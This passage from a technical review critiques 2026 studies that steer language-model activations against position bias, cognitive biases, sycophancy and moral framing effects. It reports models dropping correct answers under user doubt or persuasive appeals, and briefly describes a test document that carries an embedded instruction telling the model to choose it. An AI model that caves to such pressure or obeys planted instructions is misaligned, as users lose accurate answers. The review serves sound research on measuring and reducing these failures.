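| Facts that change over time | 19.5 | 34.7 | 38.7 | 63.2 | 65.5 | 64.1 |
| Shared names (imbalance) | 41.5 | 35.7 | 30.8 | 39.8 | 33.4 | 28.8 |
| Levels of detail (imbalance) | 34.4 | 28.7 | 25.8 | 21.8 | 23.9 | 24.0 |
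| Opposing views (imbalance) | 36.9 | 33.5 | 27.7 | 34.5 | 31.3 | 32.0 |

Llama improved on every task. GPT-OSS-20B improved less on most tasks, and its summaries of documents with different levels of detail became slightly less balanced. Editing only the first generated token also helped Llama, but on facts that change over time it raised accuracy to 25.7% instead of 38.7%. On the same facts, it lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 63.2% to 59.8%.

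The accuracy gains are weak evidence that the edit works by removing position bias, because in Llama context-aware steering alone provides 15 of the 19 points gained on facts that change over time and 9 of the 12 on flawed inferences. The balance scores are stronger evidence, since centre steering beats the alternative on all three summary tasks in Llama. But neither measure shows whether an answer stays the same when the document order changes.

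Averaging across items can also cancel the lean that the edit is meant to correct. Suppose that in one item the first document's vector is at +1 along some dimension, the second's is at −1, and the combined prompt's is at +0.5 because the model favours the first. In another item, the first document is at −1, the second at +1, and the combined prompt at −0.5. Each combined vector leans toward its first document, but the two leans cancel in the average. The average keeps whatever distinguishes prompts with several documents from prompts with one, including their length and the presence of a disagreement. It would keep a lean toward the first document only if first documents had something in common besides their position. The edit may therefore improve balance by making the model process several documents more as it would process one, which could still be useful but is different from correcting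 each item's lean toward its first document.

### Moving the answer in a question the model writes

A model that writes multiple-choice questions must also place the correct answer among the options. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, found that all ten language models they tested distributed correct answers unevenly across positions. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct made A the correct answer 47% of the time, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to favor B. Removing the letter labels generally strengthened the bias toward the first position, so the labels did not cause it.

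Before the model had written any options, probes on the question's tokens predicted with better-than-chance accuracy which slot would hold the correct answer. To test whether this information affects where the model puts the correct answer, Tang and colleagues grouped the model's own questions by that answer's slot. They subtracted the average vector for A from the average vector for B and added the difference to the model's activations while it wrote a new question. They also tried the weights of a linear classifier trained to separate the two groups, but this direction generally had a weaker effect and caused more unintended moves.

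They ran the intervention on 200 questions that the unedited Llama-3.2-3B had answered with A. The best setting, at layer 13 of 28 and the second-to-last token of the question, changed 22.2% of the answers to B. Random vectors of the same length changed 8–10%, so the direction matters, although random vectors had about 40% of its effect. Steering at the final token was less effective, perhaps because that token is usually a question mark and its vector varies little between questions.

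At layers 11–14, settings that moved up to 16% of the answers to B also moved an average of 3–6% to each of C and D. Some of the moves to B were desirable. In a question about the study of organisms and their environment, "ecology" moved from A to B and remained correct. In other cases, the model changed the question itself, replacing one about the world's largest desert with one about the largest continent, with Asia at B. The move rate also includes errors. In a question about the heat released when a substance melts, the options stayed in place but the stated answer changed from A to B, making it wrong.

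Subject matter may explain why some questions were rewritten. Llama-3.2-3B distributed answers across the slots much less evenly in history than in biology or chemistry, so the groups with answers at A and B probably contained different mixtures of subjects. The difference between their activations could then reflect topic as well as slot.

Developers have easier remedies for this task. A program can shuffle the options after the model writes them, which evens out the answer positions without changing the question. Asking the model to balance its answers also made the distribution more uniform, although small models followed the instruction less well.

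### Four families of bias in CogBias

All three methods target only order. In *CogBias* (April 2026), Huang and colleagues applied steering to a wider range of biases, which they divided into four families. Judgment biases distort estimates and decisions, for instance when one company's success raises the estimated chances of another's project. Information-processing biases make a choice depend on how information is presented. Social biases lead a model to fill gaps with stereotypes. Response biases are habits of answering, such as picking the first option in a survey. The table shows how three models behaved without intervention.

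| Family | Measure | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Average shift caused by the biasing information, in points | 4.3 | 7.7 | 2.7 |
| Information processing | Choices that follow the order | 30% | 56% | 66% |
| Social | Correct refusals to guess | 90.6% | 89.6% | 83.3% |
| Response | First option chosen (chance: 36.8%) | 79.0% | 77.1% | 77.6% |

Before steering the models, Huang and colleagues instructed them to avoid the bias. Accuracy rose by 5.9 points in the social family, but in the information-processing family it fell by 1.1 points and the models remained about as sensitive to order as before. Judgment accuracy fell by 4.4 points. The largest loss was on questions about hyperbolic discounting (overvaluing immediate rewards), where accuracy dropped from 42.8% to 21.8%.

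The response family appeared to benefit most, with its position-independence score rising by 40.5 points. This score is highest when a model picks the first option half the time. The gain cannot be credited to the instruction alone, because in Huang and colleagues' example, the version with the instruction also shuffles the options. A model that chose "get better" for its content would then pick the first option less often even if it ignored the instruction.

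### What the CogBias vectors contrast

The team's first probes were more than 99% accurate for all 30 types of judgment bias, even in the earliest layer, but they mostly detected a debiasing instruction in the control prompts.

In each new pair, both prompts contained guidance about the same heuristic, or mental shortcut, but one endorsed it and the other discouraged it. For response biases, one prompt suggested that options listed first might deserve closer consideration, while the other stated that order was not a reliable sign of quality. The average accuracy of probes trained on these pairs ranged from 93.9% for the social family to 99.8% for the judgment family.

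Matching the guidance removes the simplest confound, but the prompts still differ in wording, so a probe can succeed just by telling two pieces of advice apart. Huang and colleagues treat near-perfect accuracy in early layers as a sign that a probe relies on surface cues. The new probes remain doubtful by that standard. In Llama, the social probe was most accurate at layer 2, and the judgment probes averaged 99.8% across layers, so their accuracy in the early layers must also have been high.

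The mean differences used for steering come from the same pairs. They compare the model's activations when it is told to trust a heuristic with its activations when it is told to distrust it, regardless of whether its answer was biased. The mismatch between these instructions and the test is largest for information processing, where both versions of the guidance concern vivid, easily remembered events but the test measures whether the model's choice depends on the order of the options.

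Probes did not transfer between Llama and Qwen. Those trained on one model's activations averaged 49.7% on the other's, about chance, although the detailed figures come from the flawed first design. The two models' steering directions were also almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.01. This would be expected even if both models represented a bias in the same way, because the same dimension need not have the same meaning in separately trained models. A developer therefore needs a new vector for each model, but these results don't establish whether the models share a mechanism.

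### Reductions of 26–32% and their cost

Huang and colleagues scaled each vector to length one and subtracted it at every token in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They tried 31 strengths from 0 to 3 at three layers per model, with 100 examples per family. At the settings they selected, the bias score (the share of responses that meet a family's criterion for bias) fell by 26–32%.

| Family | Average reduction | Llama: layer, strength | Qwen: layer, strength |
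|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | 27.9% | 15, 2.6 | 0, 3.0 |
| Information processing | 28.4% | 10, 3.0 | 0, 3.0 |
| Social | 29.7% | 15, 1.7 | 10, 0.4 |
| Response | 26.0% | 15, 1.6 | 10, 0.3 |

Steering worked best in layers 0–15 of 80, whereas most probes reached their highest accuracy around layer 40. Judgment and information-processing biases needed stronger steering than the other two families, which Huang and colleagues interpret as a difference between deep reasoning shortcuts and shallower habits from training.

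To measure side effects, they tested the steered models on 25 benchmarks of medicine, reasoning, knowledge and other abilities. The abstract presents these results alongside the 26–32% reductions, but the benchmark tests used different steering strengths from those that produced the reductions. For Llama, the strength was only 0.1 in every family, and at that strength the bias score fell by 0.05–0.09. The table gives the settings and results of these tests.

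| Family | Llama: strength | Llama: accuracy change | Qwen: strength | Qwen: accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | 0.1 | +0.1 | 2.2 | −19.0 |
| Information processing | 0.1 | +0.3 | 1.8 | −10.8 |
| Social | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Response | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −1.1 |

Llama kept its abilities under steering 16 to 30 times weaker than that used for its main reported bias reductions. Huang and colleagues did test Qwen at high strengths, and with the judgment vector it lost 19 points on average and 50.5 on MedQA, a medical exam. The average may understate the damage because Qwen scored only 1.5% on one reasoning benchmark and zero on another before steering, so those scores had almost no room to fall.

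In an earlier, coarser search, accuracy also fell at high strengths. On ten elementary questions, such as the capital of France, it dropped from 100% to 6.7% at a strength of 0.5 and to zero at 1 and above. The bias score reached zero in every family at strengths between 3 and 8, where accuracy was already zero, so it may have fallen because the model no longer gave usable answers.

### Random directions work almost as well

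Huang and colleagues tested whether the vector's direction mattered by replacing the vector with 100 random ones of the same length. They measured the change in the bias score at a strength of 1.5 on 50 examples per family.

| Family | Llama: learned | Llama: random | Qwen: learned | Qwen: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | −0.121 | −0.111 | −0.120 | −0.123 |
| Information processing | −0.116 | −0.087 | −0.117 | −0.100 |
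| Social | −0.118 | −0.100 | −0.119 | −0.114 |
| Response | −0.130 | −0.145 | −0.120 | −0.122 |

Random vectors achieved 94% of the learned vectors' reduction, averaged over the eight comparisons. None of the differences was statistically significant, and random vectors did better in three cases, including response bias in both models. Vectors perpendicular to the learned direction gave similar results. A vector learned for one family also worked about as well on the others, reducing the score by 0.13 on average, compared with 0.14 on its own family.

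Random vectors reduce the bias nearly as well as the learned vector, which undermines the main reason for calling the learned vector a bias direction. The residual streams of these models have 8,192 dimensions, so a random unit vector typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.01, positive or negative, with any given direction. If subtracting the learned direction were what reduced the bias, random vectors should have almost no effect on average, because they contain so little of that direction and are equally likely to point toward it or away from it. Most of the reduction must therefore come from the size of the disturbance to the model rather than its direction.

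Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the results are consistent with such a general disturbance. They still argue that the learned vectors capture something about bias, because the vectors "consistently" outperform the controls, by 1.6% overall. However, the advantage is not consistent, since the controls do better in three of the eight comparisons.

Neither the probes nor the steering experiments show that these vectors represent bias, since the probes may respond to wording and the steering effect hardly depends on direction. The models may still have a bias direction. With 50 examples, the control could miss a modest advantage for the learned vectors, and the largest difference, for information processing in Llama, might be real. A vector built from biased and unbiased answers might also do better than one built from two kinds of advice.

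The same problem affects the comparison between models. Bias fell along similar curves in Llama and Qwen as steering strength increased (correlation 0.62), which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that the models organise biases similarly. But if almost any change to the activations lowers the score, and a larger change lowers it more, the curves would look alike even if the models organised biases differently. The same doubt applies to the two groups of biases, because the selected strengths may reflect how much disturbance each test tolerates.

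## Steering against sycophancy

An option's position is not evidence of whether the option is right, so an ideal edit would remove the effect of position entirely. A user's opinion, an expert's claim or an expression of doubt can also act as a frame added to an unchanged question. But these statements may carry real information, and an edit that makes the model ignore users would remove that information too.

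### When a user's view is evidence

Suppose a model gives its answer to a two-option question a probability of 0.9, and a user who is right on 70% of such questions disagrees. If the user's judgment is independent of the model's, the disagreement should lower the log-odds of the model's answer by ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, from 2.20 to 1.35. That is a probability of 0.79, so the model should keep its answer. If the initial probability were 0.6, the same disagreement would lower it to 0.39, and the model should switch. A relevant fact or a sound argument can justify a larger change, but repeating the same opinion more forcefully adds almost nothing.

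In many sycophancy experiments, the user's view gives the model no reason to agree. If the user doubts every answer, right or wrong, the doubt carries no information about which answers are wrong. If the user's claim is always false, the best strategy is to rule out whatever the user supports, so an edit tuned on such a test isn't penalized for making the model contrarian. To distinguish resistance from stubbornness, researchers need to measure both how often the model abandons a right answer and how often it corrects a wrong one.

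### Heads that respond to doubt

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. After each answer, the user expressed doubt and asked whether the model was sure. The unedited Gemma changed a right answer to a wrong one on 21% of the questions and a wrong answer to a right one on 11%.

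To find a direction for steering, the team compared conversations that were identical up to the model's second answer. In one version the model apologised and gave a wrong answer, and in the other it defended the right one. Probes distinguished the versions with up to 99.6% accuracy in Gemma's residual stream and 97.3% in its MLPs. Only a few attention heads, all in the middle layers, gave high accuracy. The team then pushed the outputs of the heads with the most accurate probes away from the sycophantic side, and tried the same with MLP outputs and the residual stream.

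The table shows the percentage of correct first answers that each model abandoned and the percentage of wrong first answers that it corrected. The corrected percentages are derived from the published accuracies.

| Intervention | Gemma: abandoned | Gemma: corrected | Llama: abandoned | Llama: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 24 | 51.7 | 25 |
| Prompt to stay truthful | 40.7 | 29 | 37.5 | 28 |
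| Random direction in heads | 45.1 | 30 | 42.7 | 17 |
| Probe direction in heads | 34.4 | 39 | 25.0 | 22 |
| Probe direction in MLPs | 43.9 | 23 | 44.4 | 21 |
| Probe direction in residual stream | 41.2 | 34 | 44.2 | 21 |

Steering attention heads worked best in both models, even though probes on other parts of the models were almost perfectly accurate. After steering, Gemma corrected more of its mistakes than before, and Llama corrected only slightly fewer. These corrections are the experiment's closest measure of accuracy when the user is right, but the user never offered a reason, so they measure whether the model rechecks its answer when prompted.

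The effect in Gemma is small and could easily be chance. The percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA, which would mean that Gemma abandoned 35 of 86 right answers before steering and 31 of 90 after. Llama's change, from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84, is much less likely to be chance, although steering with a random direction produced about a third of it. Steering raised the accuracy of Llama's second answers from 37.2% to 49.3%, compared with 48.2% for a prompt with an instruction to stay truthful. On another split of the dataset, with the same settings, steering raised this accuracy by only 3.6 points, assuming that the figures in that experiment's table are accuracies under the wrong heading.

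Steering along a direction associated with truthfulness, by contrast, improved Gemma's first and second answers but left the share of abandoned answers unchanged. Giving the right answer and keeping it under pressure therefore seem to depend partly on different features of the model. Apologising is also separable from abandoning an answer. On a question about dinosaurs, the steered Gemma still produced "You are absolutely correct to question me!" before repeating its correct answer. On the colour of ancient statues, however, it gave the false answer that most had been left whitish.

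### Heads that select the answer

Expressing doubt without giving a reason puts mild pressure on a model. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tests how Llama-3-8B, Gemma-3-12B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-4B respond to arguments for wrong answers. Its dataset has 489 four-option questions, each with nine appeals to logic, credibility or emotion. In the control prompt, a neutral sentence replaces the appeal. Depending on the model, 34% to 63% of the appeals turned a right answer into a wrong one, even though the prompt included an instruction that the user's arguments must not determine the answer.

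The team used activation patching to find the attention heads responsible. In Llama, restoring one head in layer 17 to its output from the neutral prompt raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 47 percentage points over 277 successful appeals. Restoring the next most effective head raised it by 12 points. Restoring only the layer-17 head's attention pattern, while leaving the information at each token unchanged, still recovered 42 points. The head mainly selects an option by attending to it, and copies that option's identity into the residual stream.

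Earlier heads influence this selection by attending to keywords in the appeal, such as the name of the wrong answer, and changing a signal at the tokens of the options. The later head, which Sun and colleagues call a decision head, then attends most to the option with the strongest signal. When the researchers raised the signal at any option, all four models chose that option more often. Appeals that didn't name the wrong answer also worked, though less often. For instance, when the researchers replaced "Herodotus" with "the Father of History", the model could still identify which option the user meant.

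Instead of ablating the decision heads, the team trained a small correction to the keys they use when the final token attends to the prompt:

$$k_j' = W_K h_j + B\left(A^\top h_j\right).$$

Here $A$ extracts two numbers from the vector $h_j$ at each token and $B$ converts them into a change to the key. Unlike a fixed steering vector, the correction depends on what the token represents. It raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points on held-out questions and preserved at least 95% of the answers to neutral prompts. The same training applied to random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. The correction also helped by 9 to 45 points against a type of appeal left out of training. Judging from the percentages, each model's test set probably had only 28 to 47 questions, so the exact gains are uncertain.

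Every appeal in this dataset supports a wrong answer, so the results cannot show whether the corrected model would still accept a good argument for the right one. A second task, in which models chose the best of four web documents for a search query, gives some reason for concern. One document contained an instruction to pick it, and training discouraged the models from choosing that document even when they would have chosen it without the instruction. After the correction, the models chose such documents 29 to 47 points less often, but 18 to 32% of their choices also changed when no document contained an instruction.

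The same heads also carry legitimate evidence. Sun and colleagues showed this with BBQ, a set of questions in which a short text leaves the answer open and a longer version supplies the missing fact, changing the right answer from "cannot be determined" to a specific person. They copied one head's output from the run with the longer text into the run with the shorter one. In Llama, copying the decision head's output alone produced the answer supported by the missing fact in 45% of 500 pairs, more than for any other head. The rate was 47% for Gemma's decision head and 40% for OLMo's. For Qwen's two decision heads it was only 6% and 1%, although they still ranked first and third among all its heads.

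Ablating these heads would therefore risk making a model less responsive to facts as well as to flattery. An intervention needs to change the signal that reaches them, and only when the argument behind it is bad. This is harder than correcting for option order because the model has to evaluate the argument.

### Steering the residual stream in Beacon

*Beacon* (Pandey, Puniya and colleagues, 2026) tested sycophancy in advice. In one item, the user asks whether to give a struggling colleague a positive review because she is going through a divorce. One response praises the user's empathy and recommends the positive review, and the other recommends honest feedback with separate support. Human annotators chose the better response based on its reasoning.

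The team built a steering vector for Qwen2.5-7B from 45 items. They appended either the right or the wrong answer letter to each prompt, then subtracted the average activation for wrong letters from the average for right ones at layer 20 of 28. When they added the vector at every token for 45 other items, accuracy rose from 66.7% to a reported 75.8%, or from about 15 errors to about 11.

Pandey and colleagues report each type of error as a share of the remaining errors. Converted into counts, the results are as follows.

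| Reason for preferring the sycophantic response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reassurance | 7 | 2 |
| Polished writing | 1 | 0 |
| Cautious, hedged agreement | 4 | 7 |
| Politer tone | 3 | 2 |

Hedged agreement rose from 27% to 64% of the errors, but this was an increase of only three items. The steering may have replaced open validation with subtler agreement, or the classification may have shifted, since under Beacon's protocol the model being tested also classifies its own errors. The overall gain is also uncertain, because a net change of four items would not be statistically significant even if steering had broken no previously correct answers.

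The contrast can also pick up label bias. The subtraction gives A minus B when the right answer is A, and B minus A when it is B. The letters cancel only if A and B are right equally often, which is impossible with 45 items. A large imbalance would leave part of the vector favouring one letter.

In every Beacon pair, the better response is meant to be the one that resists flattery. Beacon therefore does not measure accuracy when the user is right, and a model that always picked the more critical response would do well. Warnings in the prompt mostly lowered accuracy, from 93.3% to 61.3% for Gemma 2 27B and from 88.0% to 78.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. The study did not test these warnings on the Qwen model it steered, so it does not directly compare steering with prompting.

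### Steering with the most influential words

Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, used a much larger test of 855 prompts. They made these by taking 285 MMLU questions and adding a fictional expert who endorsed each of the three wrong options in turn. They repeated this with six arrangements of the text, two of which had more than one expert, on Qwen3-8B and four 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama. They counted a response as sycophantic if it matched the expert's wrong claim.

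They first used integrated gradients, which averages gradients between two inputs as refined attribution patching does, to estimate how much each input token contributed to the chosen answer. In 29 of the 30 combinations of model and arrangement, text about the expert had a larger share of the influence in sycophantic responses than in correct ones. In four of the five models, more of that influence came from the claim itself in sycophantic responses, and less from the expert's credentials. Credentials should influence the answer, since they bear on whether the claim is likely to be true. Placing the claim after the expert's biography instead of before it raised the sycophancy rate by 3 to 10 points.

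The researchers took up to 50 sycophantic responses and replaced the five most influential tokens in each prompt with padding. The steering vector $v$ is the average difference between the final-token activations with and without those tokens.

Steering lowered the sycophancy rate in all 30 combinations. The table gives the best result for each model.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.0-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 25.1% |
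| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.5% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3.0-8B | 33.7% | 24.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9% | 32.7% |

Four of the five models end within one point of each other, which Nguyen and colleagues interpret as a sign that steering largely suppresses deference. There is a less favourable explanation. If a model ignores the expert and answers a share $a$ of questions correctly, its wrong answers will match the expert's claim by coincidence one time in three. Its measured sycophancy rate is then

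$$\frac{1-a}{3}.$$

If a model ignored the user's incorrect suggestion and spread its errors evenly over the three wrong options, an accuracy of 65% would give a sycophancy rate of about 12%. A rate of 25% would correspond to an accuracy of 25%, which is what guessing achieves on four options. Always choosing the same letter would also give a rate of about 25%. The models may instead have kept much of their knowledge and some of their deference, but the sycophancy rate alone cannot rule out that steering damaged their ability to answer.

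The printed steering formula adds to this doubt. The vector $v$ contains the influence of the tokens behind sycophantic answers, so subtracting it should reduce sycophancy, but the formula adds it with a positive strength. This may be a misprint. If it is not, the reduction probably comes from disturbing the model. The researchers also built the vector and chose the layer and strength using items from the evaluation set, so the results do not show how well the method works on new questions. The expert was always wrong, so the results also do not show how accurate the model is when the expert is right.

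### Vectors for doubting personas

All these methods use examples of sycophancy to build the edit. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) asked whether such examples are necessary. They took role vectors from an existing library. Each vector is the difference between the model's activations when it plays a role, such as a skeptic or a judge, and its activations as an ordinary assistant. For comparison, they built a targeted vector from about 2,000 questions by subtracting activations for honest answers from activations for sycophantic ones.

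They tested both kinds on Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B with 300 philosophical questions. Each prompt states the user's opinion and offers two answers, one of which agrees with it, and each question appears with the answers in both orders. For each of three splits, the researchers tuned the steering strength on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. The table shows the change in the log-odds of agreeing and the percentage-point change in the share of answers that agree. Before steering, Gemma agreed 59.7% of the time and Qwen 84%.

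| Vector | Gemma: log-odds | Gemma: share | Qwen: log-odds | Qwen: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random, at the roles' strength | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |
| Random, at the targeted strength | −0.22 | −0.5 | −1.10 | −5.3 |

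The three roles averaged 68% of the targeted vector's effect on the log-odds in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. Measured by the answers themselves, however, the roles slightly outperformed the targeted vector in Gemma but achieved only 62% of its effect in Qwen. The Judge vector reduced Qwen's average preference for agreeing almost as much as the Skeptic vector did but changed far fewer answers.

These philosophical questions have no agreed right answers, so Kelkar and colleagues separately gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims to check whether steering made it reject true ones. Qwen gave the correct fact in all 16 cases without steering and with each of the Skeptic, Judge and targeted vectors. With the Devil's Advocate vector, it gave the correct fact in 13 cases and did not settle the question in the other three. This is the most direct test in any of the five studies of how steering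 affects responses to a user who is right, but it is very small and covers only one model. An AI reviewer graded the responses knowing which vector had been used for each one, and gave credit whenever the correct fact appeared, even alongside misleading agreement with a false claim.

### Why different vectors have similar effects

The role vectors are nearly perpendicular to the targeted one, with cosine similarities below 0.17 in absolute value. This does not show that they reduce sycophancy through separate mechanisms. For a small push $v$, the change in the log-odds of agreeing is roughly $g \cdot v$, where $g$ is the gradient of those log-odds. If $g = (1, 1)$, the perpendicular vectors $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$ each lower the log-odds by 1. Later layers may map many different changes to the same choice between two letters.

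The result is evidence against the targeted vector being the model's only sycophancy direction. In Gemma, the vectors for the doubting roles have zero or slightly positive similarity to the targeted vector, which supposedly points toward sycophancy. Adding them therefore moves the activations slightly in that direction, if at all, yet agreement still falls.

The names of the roles also do not reliably explain the effect. Steering toward a contrarian reduced sycophancy in Gemma, whereas steering away from one reduced it in Qwen. Vectors for a peacekeeper and a pacifist did not clearly increase agreement in Gemma, as they should have if a vector simply transferred its role's attitude toward the user.

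Part of the similarity arises because disturbing the model in any direction has some effect, as with the CogBias vectors. This part seems small in Gemma, since random vectors barely changed the log-odds. In Qwen, random vectors at the targeted vector's strength produced more than half of its reduction on average, and their effects varied so much that neither the targeted vector nor the roles could be clearly distinguished from them.

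Measuring the share of agreeing answers can also make different edits look alike. In Gemma, all four learned vectors brought this share to about 50–51%. An impartial model would agree half the time on this test, but so would a model that always chose option A, because each question appears in both orders. The unsteered Gemma already had a 93% bias toward option A. Without the influence of the user's opinion, that bias could determine most answers, and any strong enough vector would then bring agreement close to 50%.

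A more informative comparison would test whether a role vector and a targeted vector reduce sycophancy through the same attention heads. Sun and colleagues held the attention of their decision heads fixed while changing earlier layers, and this suppressed most of the changes in the answer. Researchers could do the same while applying each vector to the same model. If both reductions in sycophancy disappeared, the vectors would both act through those heads despite their different directions. Researchers could then add the missing fact from a BBQ question to the user's message and check whether the steered model still used it.

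## Steering judgments that change with wording

In a sycophancy test, the user's opinion is a separate statement that a researcher can add or remove. Other framing effects come from how the whole prompt is written, including who tells the story and what form the answer must take. Rewording a story often changes some of its content too, so the right verdict may also change.

### How far moral verdicts move

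*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measured these effects using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Four models from 2024 or 2025 (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or gave no verdict. Another model rewrote the posts, and two reviewers who checked 100 of the rewrites agreed that all preserved the core conflict.

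| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (the three repeats did not all agree) | 8.3% |
| Small edits, such as a different irrelevant detail | 7.5% |
| An added persuasive remark | 10.8% |
| New narration | 24.3% |
| Same instructions, moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Free-form advice with no instructions | 55.0% |

Small edits changed no more verdicts than chance variation does, but rewriting the narration changed about three times as many. Much of this effect may come from losing the forum's style and vocabulary, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute it to point of view. The original posts were already in the first person, yet a first-person rewrite that dropped the forum's conventions and ended with "Am I at fault?" changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for a third-person version.

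The last three rows are not directly comparable with the others. They come from 100 posts chosen to represent four verdicts equally, whereas more than half of the verdicts in the full set blamed the other party. Those verdicts were the most stable, so the smaller sample contains a larger share of fragile cases. The 55% also includes classification errors, because a model sorted the free-form advice into the five categories. Two people who sorted a sample of the responses agreed on only 66% of them.

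Even so, the answer format clearly affects the models' judgments. Across a larger sample of 1,200 original and rewritten posts, the models blamed the narrator in 38.2% of cases when they had to give a verdict first, but in only 9.2% when they gave free-form advice. An edit that made verdicts consistent across different tellings of a story could leave this effect of format unchanged.

### When a verdict should change

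In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea because caffeine often gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him. The events are the same in both versions, which suggests a framing effect. But the new sentence might also be evidence that he is unwilling to consider her side, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that some such changes in judgment could be reasonable.

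A workable test is whether the new version changes what happened, what the people knew or what they owed to each other. If it does, the verdict may change; if it only redescribes the same facts, the verdict should stay the same. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, offer cases on both sides of this line. In one of their scenarios, a gang has taken hostages, and killing its leader is the only way to save them. They modify such scenarios in three ways:

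- A consequentialist version spells out the benefit of breaking the rule, for instance that it prevents greater loss of life.
- An emotional version describes the victims' suffering vividly.
- A relational version replaces strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as family.

The first two versions mostly emphasise facts that the scenario already implies, whereas the third changes a fact. Measuring the model can't settle the moral dispute over whether family ties justify breaking a rule. Human answers don't provide a clear target either. In a survey of 132 people on 20 scenarios, all three versions made respondents more willing to break the rule, by 12.2 percentage points for relationships, 10.5 for emotion and 8.3 for consequences. Most of the 22 models that Sauter and Schirmer tested responded most strongly to consequences.

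A steering vector can't settle whether a detail should affect a judgment. If one set of its training prompts mentions family and the other mentions strangers, the vector will amplify or suppress the influence of family, whether or not it is relevant. To teach the distinction, a researcher would need some pairs of prompts in which rewording the story should not change the verdict, and others in which a new fact should. The researcher would then have to test the intervention on both kinds.

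### Steering toward and away from context

Sauter and Schirmer measure a model's response to context with the contextual preference shift,

$$\text{CPS}(x) = P(\text{break the rule} \mid \text{scenario with context}) - P(\text{break the rule} \mid \text{base scenario}).$$

If a model breaks the rule in 30% of its answers to the base scenario and 40% with the context, its shift is 0.10. The measure averages over both orders of the actions, three question formats and ten repetitions to keep position and question format from affecting it. Most shifts in the 22 models were between 0.05 and 0.15.

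They then steered one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 106 training scenarios $i$, they subtracted the activation for the base version from the activation for the version with context. The steering vector is a weighted average of these differences $u_i$:

$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i u_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \max\left(0,\; P_i^{\text{context}} - P_i^{\text{base}}\right),$$

where $P_i$ is the probability of breaking the rule. Scenarios in which the context had no effect, or made the model follow the rule more strictly, receive no weight. The researchers added $\alpha s$ to the residual stream at every token and rescaled the result to its original length. They tested strengths $\alpha$ from −5 to 5 on 32 new scenarios.

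Steering worked in both directions. Each unit of strength changed the preference shift by 0.022 for consequences, 0.026 for emotion and 0.017 for relationships. A strength of about −4 cancels the consequentialist shift of 0.089, and about −1 cancels the emotional shift of 0.024. A strength of −5 overcorrects for emotion rather than making the model insensitive to it. The fitted line reaches −0.11, so the steered model is less willing to break the rule when the prompt describes the suffering than the unsteered model is without that description.

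These results compare answers to the two versions when only the version with context is steered. An operator who installed the vector would normally steer both. Sauter and Schirmer also applied the vectors to base scenarios, and the slopes were about the same. The last column of the table combines the two sets of slopes to estimate the gap between the versions when both are steered.

| Added context | Shift before steering | Slope with context | Slope on base scenario | Strength that cancels the shift | Gap if both are steered |
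|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 0.089 | 0.022 | 0.025 | −4.0 | 0.10 |
| Emotion | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.028 | −0.9 | 0.03 |
| Relationship | 0.058 | 0.017 | 0.020 | −3.4 | 0.07 |

On this estimate, steering both versions doesn't reduce the gap. The vectors seem to make the model more or less willing to break rules in general, rather than changing how much it responds to context. The estimate assumes that steering has a linear effect, but the probability of breaking a rule can't fall below zero. Strong negative steering might therefore shrink the gap, but only because the model would follow the rule in every version.

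How the researchers built the vector helps explain this. In every scenario with a positive weight, the context pushed the model toward breaking the rule, so the average difference contains that push as well as the context. An operator could apply the vector only to prompts with emotional or relational details, but would need another way to detect those details and decide whether they are relevant.

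Sauter and Schirmer also tried system prompts that told the model to discount or emphasise each kind of context. Steering at strength 5 increased the shift more than the prompts did. The prompt to discount consequences pushed the shift further below zero than steering at −5 did, which is not a better result because the ideal shift is zero.

The reported side effects are a loss of 1 to 3 points on general benchmarks. This average hides larger changes on ETHICS, a set of moral judgment tasks. Suppressing emotion at strength −5 lowered accuracy on commonsense morality from 70.8% to 58.6%, and suppressing consequences lowered accuracy on the utilitarian questions from 70.1% to 61.5%. Accuracy on two of the five parts of ETHICS stayed at chance, about 50%, at every strength, so those parts could hardly reveal any damage.

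### A change in reasoning or a push toward approval

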